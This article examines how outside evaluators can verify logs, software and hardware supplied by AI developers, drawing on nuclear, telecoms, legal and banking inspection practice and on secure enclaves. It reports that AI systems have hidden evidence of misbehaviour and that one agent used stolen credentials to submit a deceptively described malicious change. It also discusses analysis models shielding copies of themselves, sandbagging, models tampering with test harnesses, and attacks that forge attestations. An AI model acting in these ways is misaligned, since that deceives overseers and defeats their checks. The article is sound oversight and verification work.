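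The developer still owns all of these systems, but a false account would have to be consistent across all of them, which is harder to arrange because each usually has different administrators. Records held by outsiders are better still. After an attack on another company, for example, the victim has its own logs, which the developer doesn't control.

Employees can also tell an evaluator about records it did not know to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI's November terms weaken this check by barring Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which is a useful safeguard.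 But an employee who wants to report something awkward still has to expect that the company may hear of it.

An evaluator can bring its own analysis software, or write it on site, and run it on a raw export of the data. To test a tool supplied by the developer, the evaluator can add 20 made-up incidents to a copy of the logs and check whether the tool finds them all. This test would also reveal ordinary bugs, which are much more likely than sabotage. The AI systems themselves could also tamper with the tools. In October, METR argued that tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical infrastructure because the systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

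A cryptographic commitment can stop a developer from secretly changing its logs after it learns what the evaluator is looking for. Every night, a program computes a short fingerprint of that day's logs and sends it to the evaluator or another outsider. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing a single character in the logs would change it. When the evaluator receives the logs, it recomputes the fingerprint on a machine it trusts and checks that the two match. This method can't detect changes made before the nightly fingerprint, or events that nobody logged. It works best as a routine that starts long before an incident, when nobody knows which records will matter.

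Evaluators should describe the developer's equipment in their published report, even if they cannot fully check it. METR already makes similar disclosures about its contracts. It opened its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a "note on independence", disclosing that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR also disclosed that it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

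A short note on equipment should tell readers who owned the laptops, whether the host could read the evaluators' notes, who selected the records, and which findings rest on data that the evaluators could not compare with another source. METR and Redwood made a good start by disclosing that they had used OpenAI's devices under escort. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also want evaluators to state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions independently in the pilot, so readers cannot tell how much is missing from the summary.

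### When the developer's model reads the evidence

The logs of a large AI incident can be far too long for people to read. During their six days at OpenAI, the investigators from METR and Redwood "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, according to their report, quoted by Mother Jones. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. METR estimated that the work would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's ordinary prices, and OpenAI paid for it.

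Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". In one example from the report, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under a harmless-sounding description. The AI summary of that transcript did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another AI agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the step.

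The investigators found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately downplayed the behaviour, and incompetence could explain both mistakes. But a model from the same family as those under investigation may share their idea of what counts as acceptable, and would then overlook the same things in every transcript. It would be worse if a model deliberately protected copies of itself. Using the developer's model for analysis also gives the developer more control, because the developer serves the model, can alter it, and can log every question the evaluators ask about the evidence.

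Models from other companies would be less likely to share a blind spot, but the developer would have to allow its confidential logs onto a competitor's servers. A model with public weights avoids this, because the evaluators can run it on a computer inside the building. It may be less capable than the developer's best model, so the evaluators could run both and read the transcripts where the two models disagree.

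They should also measure how often the analysis fails. One way is to mix in transcripts that people have already judged and count how many of the harmful ones the model flags. Another is to read a random sample of those it has passed as harmless. Suppose the model passes 100,000 transcripts, and researchers read 300 of them without finding a mistake. They can then be about 95% confident that the model is wrong about no more than 1% of the transcripts it passed. That could still be up to 1,000 harmful transcripts, so the sample supports the claim that such behaviour was uncommon, but not that it was absent. Six days on site leave little time to read even 300 long transcripts carefully, which is a good reason to ask for more time as well as better equipment.

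## How do inspectors in other fields handle equipment supplied by the inspected party?

Nuclear inspectors, telecoms engineers, patent experts and bank supervisors also examine organisations with secrets, often using the organisations' own equipment. Some inspectors take control of the equipment, while others leave it with the organisation and check its output elsewhere, usually backed by the authority of a court or regulator.

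### Shared instruments in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In automated plants it needs expensive instruments built into the production areas, and it often shares them with the plant's operator. Tolk and Zendel (2009) give the arguments for and against sharing in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*. Sharing saves money, exposes inspectors to less radiation and can yield data that the agency could not otherwise get. But an operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs can defeat it more easily, and outsiders may doubt the agency's independence.

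The agency therefore shares the instrument but keeps control of it. Specialists first look for ways to cheat the instrument in that plant, and a deputy director general must approve the arrangement. The instrument, its sensors and its cables sit in enclosures that reveal tampering, under seals that the operator may open only when the IAEA is present. Only the agency installs software updates. A cryptographic check, applied before anyone could alter the data, shows which sensor produced a reading, when, and whether it has changed since.

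Operators often ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that trusting operators would let them alter the equipment or the data, so the agency must treat every partner as a potential adversary unless its Director General directs otherwise. An AI evaluator could adopt the same policy and ask for seals or independent copies without accusing anyone. Tolk and Zendel also write that, without adequate protections, the only valid answer to whether anybody has ever tampered with the agency's equipment is "I don't know". For the same reason, the lack of any public report that an AI developer has interfered with an evaluator's laptop is weak evidence that none has.

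The agency also controls when the operator sees the data. Suppose a plant holds 100 kilograms of material and the agency's instrument reads 99 because of measurement error. An operator who sees the reading first can declare 99 kilograms and remove one. The operator must therefore declare before the agency shares its result. An AI evaluator can easily adopt the same rule, for instance by having a developer report how many harmful actions its monitors missed before the evaluator reveals its own count.

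When an operator's instruments don't meet these conditions, the agency may use their data only to check consistency with other evidence, unless it can authenticate the data another way. By that standard, much of what an evaluator reads on a developer's laptop could be used only for consistency checks.

### Warheads and the yes-or-no machine

Inspectors who verify the dismantling of a nuclear warhead have a harder problem, because the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals its design. Researchers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, which measures the object, compares the result with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector that a pass is genuine. If the host owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light",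 says Princeton researcher Alexander Glaser in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019).

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a practice inspection of nuclear weapon dismantlement that the two countries held in June 2009. Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The host supplied everything the inspectors used inside the dismantling area, including pens and numbered notepads. Its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could use their own equipment only in an office outside the secure area.

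The inspectors still kept one check that the host did not control. Before the host's seals went into the secure area, the inspectors covered them with glue containing glitter. They later photographed the seals and compared the images in the office using their own software. A host can replace a seal with an identical one but would struggle to reproduce the random pattern of glitter.

The two countries had designed the information barrier together, from standard commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then closely examine the one removed. The device deleted its data after each result. It confirmed the expected material all four times, and both teams reported high confidence.

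That confidence deserves some caution, since this was an exercise between friendly countries. Nobody authenticated the host's equipment, and some seals began to peel off the painted walls. No measurement could show that the object was the declared weapon to begin with. The two countries call this the "initialization problem". An AI evaluator who receives logs or a model checkpoint has the same problem, because seals and fingerprints can show that nobody has changed the files since, but not that they were the right ones.

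The countries swapped roles for an exercise in 2010, and Britain, as host, put security first. It supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to a presentation by the UK Government (2012). The Norwegian inspectors fared worse than the British had. Britain would not explain how the weapon's container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or the radiation detector would work on it. They also did not get a clear understanding of the building, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

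The 2015 paper distinguishes trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to catch it cheating, and warns that inspectors can mistake trust for confidence. Relations between the teams grew friendlier as the 2009 exercise went on, and the same is likely to happen between a developer's staff and evaluators who spend months in its office.

### A computer simple enough to check

Kütt and Glaser (2019) write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that about thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that satisfied both hosts and inspectors. They blame the electronics, which are too complex for anyone to rule out a hidden switch. Their prototype uses an Apple IIe home computer, whose 1970s 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip.

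Enthusiasts have photographed and mapped the 6502 processor so thoroughly that inspectors and the inspected party both know what every transistor should do. It is also implausible that a manufacturer forty years ago planted a flaw that would defeat an inspection program nobody had yet written.

The device counts gamma rays in 12 energy bands and compares each count M with the count T from a trusted reference object. It adds up (M − T)²/T over all the bands. If the reference gives 20,000 counts in a band and the new object gives 20,400, that band adds 400²/20,000 = 8. An object passes if the total is below a threshold, which Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set at 100. They made 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the totals clearly separated the two. At the radiation levels expected in an inspection, a measurement would take two to three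 minutes.

A host could still put a modern counterfeit chip in an old case. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for such counterfeits with X-ray microscopy or by confirming the age of the parts. The prototype also needs two newly built cards, one to power the detector and one to digitise its signal, and somebody would have to check those too. The reliability of the comparison still depends on the reference object, so the initialization problem remains.

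### Choosing devices at random

A hidden switch can make a device behave correctly during tests and falsify results in real use, so ordinary testing cannot rule one out. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, therefore recommends buying parts anonymously, so that nobody knows which ones to alter, and selecting devices at random for inspection. A trusted laboratory takes the selected devices apart, often destroying them, and never returns them to use.

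Suppose the host supplies N devices, of which it has altered k, and the inspector dismantles m. The chance of finding at least one altered device is

1 − C(N−k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m devices from N. With ten devices and three dismantled, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible choices. If one device is altered, C(9, 3) = 84 of those choices miss it, so the inspector has a 30% chance of finding it. If five are altered, only C(5, 3) = 10 choices miss them all, and the chance rises to about 92%.

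The inspector is better protected than the 30% chance suggests, because the host also needs an altered device to take the actual measurement. The odds below assume the inspector picks the measuring device at random from the remaining seven.

| Devices altered, out of ten | Inspector finds an altered one | Inspector finds none, then uses an altered one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
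| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

The host's best strategy is to alter two devices, but this succeeds about one time in eight, and the inspector catches the host more than half the time. If the host chose which of the seven devices to use, it could alter just one and succeed 70% of the time.

All these figures hold only if dismantling an altered device reveals the alteration. If the laboratory cannot recognise a certain kind of alteration, it could take apart all ten devices and find nothing.

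An evaluator could use this method on a developer's laptops, choosing one to work on and a few to send to an independent laboratory. The selection has to happen before the laptops hold anything confidential because, as Tolk notes, it is impossible once a device has measured a sensitive item. But after the selection, the company can still send new software over the network to the chosen laptop alone. The evaluator would therefore need a rule like the IAEA's on updates, barring any change to that laptop without the evaluator's approval.

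### Huawei's code and the British reviewers

Britain allowed the Chinese company Huawei to supply its telephone networks on condition that specialists examined the products. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei ultimately owned it, but the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products HCSEC examined. HCSEC's 39 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The head of the NCSC chaired the board that oversaw HCSEC, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

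The centre reported damaging findings even though the company owned it. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), the centre found critical flaws in 2019 in equipment that connects customers to the network, and British operators had to take extraordinary measures. The NCSC attributed such defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. It found that in 2019 three reports, all on minor issues, had reached Huawei before the centre formally disclosed them to the NCSC or the network operators. But the audit did not cover physical access to the centre or access to its computers, which matter most when the inspected company owns the building.

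The centre's longest struggle was to show that the source code it reviewed matched the binaries running in British networks. Without a match, Huawei could in principle show reviewers a clean version and ship one with a backdoor, as Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* points out. The centre first tried to match the two in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's delivery team had been sending only extracts of the source code. Huawei promised the full code in 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017.

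By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but each match was still a "bespoke project" rather than a routine result of how Huawei worked. Meanwhile, four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, which multiplied the work. The 2021 report again gives eight matching builds and describes the progress as in line with expectations.

The remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who translates the same source code with the same tools and settings gets the same binary, bit for bit. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* says the NCSC wanted one for every Huawei product in Britain, and calls them "repeatable builds". Many builds fail this test for trivial reasons. The tools may insert the current time or the name of a folder, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Programmers can prevent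 this by fixing the date, sorting the files and recording the exact version of every tool.

A reviewer can then build the program on an independent computer and compare its fingerprint with that of the software in use. The reviewer has to take the second fingerprint from equipment in service, because a supplier could provide a matching file but install a different one. Both builds could also contain the backdoor Thompson described if they used the same altered compiler.

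AI developers could offer reproducible builds of their monitoring software and log viewers, which are ordinary programs. Model weights are harder to reproduce because repeating a training run would cost about as much as the original, and small numerical differences between runs would normally produce different weights.

### Rival experts in American patent cases

In American patent suits, a company often has to show its source code to experts working for a competitor. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a model order for this. Under that order, the company puts the code on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a secured room that is usually at its lawyers' office. The experts can search and read the code but cannot copy it to any storage device. They may ask for paper copies of limited portions they need for court papers.

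The company may watch the experts, but only to make sure that nobody copies the code. This rule would suit embedded AI evaluators well, because the developer could guard against copying without being allowed to study what the evaluator finds interesting.

The experts cannot confirm from the computer alone that the code on it is complete or matches the product, so they rely on the judge's authority. Lawyers can question the company's engineers under oath, and the court can order the company to produce missing files and penalise it for withholding or destroying evidence. The experts also work for the company's opponent, which has a strong interest in finding gaps.

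### Bank inspectors and their powers

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and sends teams to inspect them. These inspectors work under conditions similar to those of an embedded AI evaluation. Under the ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), the bank should provide a lockable room near the areas under inspection, with secured offices, workstations, telephones and internet access. The bank may also host the team's email. Inspectors get read-only access to all relevant systems and may not accept rights to change anything, which protects them from accusations that they altered a record.

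Inspectors check the bank's data by recalculating figures, examining samples of loans and sometimes asking the bank's counterparties to confirm a transaction. If inspectors ask a borrower to confirm a loan, a bank that falsified it on its own systems would also need the borrower to lie. The guide doesn't require inspectors to authenticate the bank's workstations.

Under Articles 10 to 13 of the regulation that governs the ECB's supervision of banks, ECB inspectors can enter a bank's premises, demand and copy documents, and require explanations from staff of any rank. The bank normally gets at least five working days' notice, but the ECB can send a team unannounced. The bank may appoint a contact person, but inspectors can approach other employees without that person present. If anyone obstructs the inspectors, national authorities must help, although some countries require a judge's permission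 first.

A bank that disputes the draft report has two weeks to comment. The inspectors decide whether to change the draft, and attach the bank's comments and their own replies to the final version. The final report goes to the bank and its supervisors, not the public, so it doesn't need to be redacted for publication.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The program in Kütt and Glaser's device is about 4,000 bytes. The model that Mistral lost is about 35 million times as large, and nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. Equipment simple enough for both sides to check is therefore realistic only for small jobs around the model, such as recording the nightly fingerprints of a developer's logs.

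AI systems also change too fast for the British approach to Huawei. The British centre that evaluated Huawei's equipment took eight years to get from its first failed attempt to eight matched builds, while an AI developer may change its internal tools every week. Even Huawei's slower changes caused problems. American sanctions forced the company to replace components, and in July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products, partly because it doubted it could still provide enough assurance. A one-time certification of an AI system will soon be out of date, so the checks have to be automatic and frequent.

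Models, programs and logs can be copied, which makes seals less useful but random selection easier. A seal works on a warhead container because there is only one of it. A developer can keep one copy of a model or log for the evaluator and use another, and a seal on the first would not reveal the second. The main drawback of random selection is that taking an item apart can destroy it, but an evaluator can take apart a copy of a program and leave the original intact. The evaluator can also keep a duplicate of the logs for later comparison.

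The biggest difference between inspectors in other fields and evaluators of AI models is legal power. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments cites US laws on on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Embedded evaluations at AI companies have so far relied on chief executives' promises and on contracts the companies negotiated. An ECB inspector can accept using the bank's workstation because the inspector can demand the same data by another route, arrive without warning and call on the authorities if the bank refuses. An evaluator who gets only the locked room and the read-only account has the least important part of that arrangement. Until evaluators have comparable powers, the nuclear precedents are the better model for them, because inspectors there assume that the host might cheat, so they bring their own glitter for tamper-evident seals.

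## Can protected hardware give both sides an environment they trust?

In a warhead inspection, an information barrier measures a secret object and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. Confidential computing applies the same idea to AI evaluations, using commercial chips. The developer loads its model weights and the evaluator loads its questions into a trusted execution environment (TEE), which keeps each side's secrets from the other and releases only the agreed results. This protection works fairly well against people who control the machine's software but much less well against people who can open the machine, and in an evaluation those people may work for the developer.

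### A protected evaluation, step by step

A server normally has to decrypt data before computing with it, so the server's administrators can read it. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as a separation of roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

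The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) uses these signatures to build an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions for a closed model.

1. The two sides agree on all the software that will run, including the operating system, the code that runs the model and the harness, and on which results may leave. To write its part, each side can practise on a mock version of the other's material, with the right format but invented contents.
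2. One side starts the machine. As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes its fingerprint, and the processor signs the list of fingerprints. This signed list is the attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. The attestation must contain a random number that the checking side has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old one as new.
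4. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The developer uses it to send the enclave the key to the encrypted weights, and the evaluator does the same for the questions. Nobody outside the enclave can use either key.
5. The model answers the questions, the harness marks the answers, and the score goes to whoever the two sides agreed should receive it. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

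The side that starts the machine gains only one extra power, the ability to switch it off. A fingerprint is of little use unless the evaluator knows which source code produced it, so the software needs reproducible builds. If several outsiders rebuild the software, a single honest one is enough to expose a substitution.

Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), so an enclave that covered only the main processor would leave the weights exposed on the GPU, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* points out. The evaluator therefore needs one attestation for the processor and another for the GPU, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing.

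Step 1 is awkward when the code that runs the model is itself a trade secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as matrix multiplication, that cannot send data anywhere. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot pass on the questions. But this check does not guarantee a genuine score, because code that uses only permitted arithmetic could still change the model's answers.

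### What the trials have demonstrated

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a trial with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the setup, which used an H100 GPU and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. As stand-ins for real secrets, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset. The work took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code.

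*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents the trial as proof that a government body and an AI company can share control of an evaluation. The claim is fair, but the trial could not show whether either party would trust an enclave with something valuable. OpenMined acknowledges this limitation in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

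Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that publishes its results in a form anyone can check. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The Amazon enclaves it used did not support GPUs, so it ran at fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU. Using processors similar to the enclave's raised the cost more than 20-fold, to $2.61, and running inside the enclave roughly doubled that, to $5.80.

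*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial at Google DeepMind in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts. The model ran on one H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers to their questions themselves.

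For the first time, two evaluators and a developer were willing to put real secrets into the enclave. But Trask and colleagues admit to several gaps that increase the evaluators' reliance on Google. Gemini depends on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds of Google's operating system for the enclave because this requires private signing keys. A Google service also both signed and verified the attestation report.

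Google was therefore the developer, the cloud provider and the verifier. This arrangement protects well against questions accidentally entering training data, a real problem and the one the paper stresses, but less well against a company that wants to read the questions.

The trial also involved a small model. It can have had at most 40 billion parameters, because its uncompressed weights took two bytes each and the GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, which would require a cluster of GPUs. They also report no running times, and their figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead comes from an NVIDIA blog post.

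Developers have their own reasons to want protected hardware. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), OpenAI has called for trusted computing on AI chips, Anthropic has co-written a paper on it, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. But these companies mainly want to prevent theft of their model weights, and an enclave built for that purpose may do nothing to hide an evaluator's questions from the developer.

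### Looking inside the model

These trials sent the model prompts and collected its answers, but many white-box tests need a model's activations, which developers don't want outsiders to take away. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes adding two layers to the enclave to make such tests acceptable to developers. One is an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", a standard set of tools that gives evaluators analytical signals from the model without revealing its raw parameters. The other is a "governed egress pipeline", which controls what leaves the enclave to limit how much of the model anyone could extract.

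Suppose an evaluator wants to train a probe that detects sandbagging from the activations in one layer. If the layer produces 8,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, 1,000 texts of 500 tokens yield 8 gigabytes of activations. Under this kind of design, the evaluator could train the probe inside the enclave and take away only its accuracy, which is a few bytes.

The ICML proposal also includes a formal threat model, which defines the attackers the design must withstand, and an analysis of the remaining risks. It describes three ways to deploy the system that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more developers will accept at least one. According to the proposal, the underlying hardware is production-ready, but the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested.

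Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has built and tested part of a similar design. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had already examined how to secure evaluators' access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. In 2026 Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from AISI that copies out activations. The planned system would also let evaluators alter activations to see how the model's behaviour changes, track which of its specialised sub-networks handle a text, and measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

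*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7% in ordinary use and by about 33% with vllm-lens attached. Normally, a GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token. vllm-lens cannot copy activations during a replay, so it turns the recordings off, and the CPU then has to send the GPU each operation separately over the encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used, so the slowdown figures need independent confirmation.

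The percentages leave out the larger slowdown, which comes from losing the recordings. In the most detailed timings, apparently from another model, a task took 0.445 seconds in normal operation, 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens, and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens and confidential computing. Looking inside the model under protection thus took almost five times as long as ordinary use, but most of the delay would have occurred without the protection. The delay is manageable for a few thousand prompts, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to reduce it by switching off the recordings only for the layers under study.

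### What both sides still have to trust

An enclave in principle removes the cloud company's administrators and most of the machine's ordinary software from the trusted computing base (TCB), but several components remain in it.

| Component | How its failure would break the guarantee | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | A hidden flaw, or a maker that helps the machine's owner | Chips from companies with no stake in the result |
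| Firmware inside the chips | A bug that lets the owner read protected memory | Refusing versions older than an agreed minimum |
| Signing keys | A thief with a key can sign false attestations | Accepting signatures only from named chips |
| Attestation service | It approves a machine that it should reject | Each side checks the attestation itself |
| Agreed code | A bug or hidden function sends secrets out | Independent review and reproducible builds |
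| Physical custody | Someone with access to the hardware attacks it | A neutral site, seals and inspections |

The chip maker is the hardest trusted party to remove, unless the design uses no trusted chips. Evaluators can at least make sure it is independent of the developer. Amazon both designed the enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used and ran the cloud, so anyone relying on them must trust Amazon in both roles. Similarly, if Google tested Gemini on its own AI chips, an attestation from those chips would give an outsider little more assurance than Google's word.

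Outsiders cannot read or rebuild the lowest layer of firmware. When the security company CENSUS tested confidential GPUs, attestation mostly worked as expected, but nobody could independently verify the firmware it depends on. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) warns that attestation cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. Manufacturers can publish their firmware or commission outside audits, but they have little commercial incentive to do so.

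ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but considers it a significant extra layer of defence. Evaluators should also treat it as an extra layer, and keep the contract and other checks they would want without an enclave.

### The right software, but which weights?

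Attestation shows which software the machine loaded. The weights are data that arrive later, so an enclave can run the agreed program on a weaker model, an early checkpoint or a version that the developer never intends to release, and the attestation would still be valid. Attestation also does not show that the test is sound. If the answer key is wrong, the score will be wrong even though the enclave ran the test correctly.

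Schnabl and colleagues show how a published fingerprint of the weights would narrow the first gap. During the audit, the enclave computes fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the questions, signs a statement that links all three to the score, and publishes it in a public log. When the developer later offers the model to customers, it runs the model in another enclave, which looks up the statement and starts only if the weights match the published fingerprint. Each customer can receive a signed confirmation that the answer came from the audited model.

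Suppose the audited weights have the fingerprint 7F3A and the developer later swaps in a cheaper model with the fingerprint C210. The deployment enclave would stop. If the developer served the cheaper model without an enclave, customers who checked for the confirmation would find it missing. The confirmation is much stronger evidence of the model's identity than a substitution test, which infers the identity from the model's answers.

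Every update and every compressed copy of a model has a different fingerprint and needs a new statement. Schnabl and colleagues let the enclave compress the model itself and certify that the compressed version came from the full one. But this doesn't prove that the two behave the same way. On a general-knowledge test, their compressed Llama scored 51.4% in the enclave, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on a GPU, although some of the difference came from other settings. An audit of a compressed model is therefore weak evidence about the full one.

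The audit and deployment enclaves would also have to fingerprint the system prompt, filters and routing rules, or a developer could deploy the audited weights with different instructions.

Another limit is that ordinary attestation would not detect a model tampering with its own test, because the processor takes the fingerprints as the software loads. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its harness or sandbox, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. They also warn that an administrator with access could change the code after the enclave had signed. Detecting a model's tampering as it happens would require software that keeps taking fingerprints during the test, along with the live monitor that a risky evaluation needs anyway.

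### Physical attacks for less than $1,000

In autumn 2025, researchers announced three attacks on enclaves, all of which require physical access to the server.

KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes it alongside WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on newer machines and cites earlier research that put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000.

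| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Intel calls it out of scope but says a feature of newer processors helps |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA's confidential computing | Intel and AMD call it out of scope |

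SGX and TDX are Intel's enclaves, SEV-SNP is AMD's, and "out of scope" means that the companies never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel took this position on Battering RAM and WireTap, and kept it for the newer attack in its later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. Both companies had documented this limit beforehand. But Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", and many customers surely thought so too.

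TEE.fail matters most for evaluations because it yields the keys that sign attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from an Intel machine whose security status was up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false attestation on any machine, including one with no protection. The researchers also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran unprotected AI programs that appeared to be protected.

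A large cloud company that rents an enclave to a bank has little to gain from attacking its own hardware, but a developer that holds the machine during its own evaluation has more. It could use the attack to read the evaluator's questions, or to run a different model and send the evaluator a valid signature. No developer has been reported to have done this, but such a company could easily afford the $1,000, and KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

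If the evaluator holds the machine instead, the questions are safe, but the weights depend on protection that hobbyists could now break. Few developers would accept that, and they would be right to refuse, because nobody can take back stolen weights, whereas an evaluator whose test is stolen can write a new one.

### Who should keep the machine?

A neutral data centre gives neither side that advantage. *TRUCE* (2024), a study of private benchmarks, treats a trusted third party and an enclave as separate options, but the two work better together. The data centre's guards keep the developer and the evaluator away from the hardware, and the enclave keeps the data centre's ordinary staff from reading what runs inside it. A thief would have to get past the guards and break the enclave.

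The machine needs to be at a site that is actually neutral. Several large cloud companies develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do, so they should not host the machine when one of those models is being tested. Even if the weights are encrypted, the developer also has to send them to a building it does not control, and it may refuse to do this for its most valuable model.

The sealed machine could then stay with the developer. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting attestations only from specific processors in places known to be secure. Intel says that owners can show during attestation which machines they control. An evaluator could choose one of several new servers at random, inspect it, record the identity of its processor, and close the case with glitter seals like those in the British and Norwegian exercise. The evaluator would then reject attestations from any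 other processor. An attack may leave no trace in the software, but someone would still have to open the sealed case.

The seals reveal an attack but don't prevent it, so the evaluator has to check them before publishing. If a seal is broken, the evaluator can discard the result, which is enough to protect the score. This doesn't protect questions about weapons, because the developer would already have read them by the time the evaluator found the broken seal. Tests with such questions belong in the neutral data centre. In the longer term, manufacturers could build tamper-evident features into the AI chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests.

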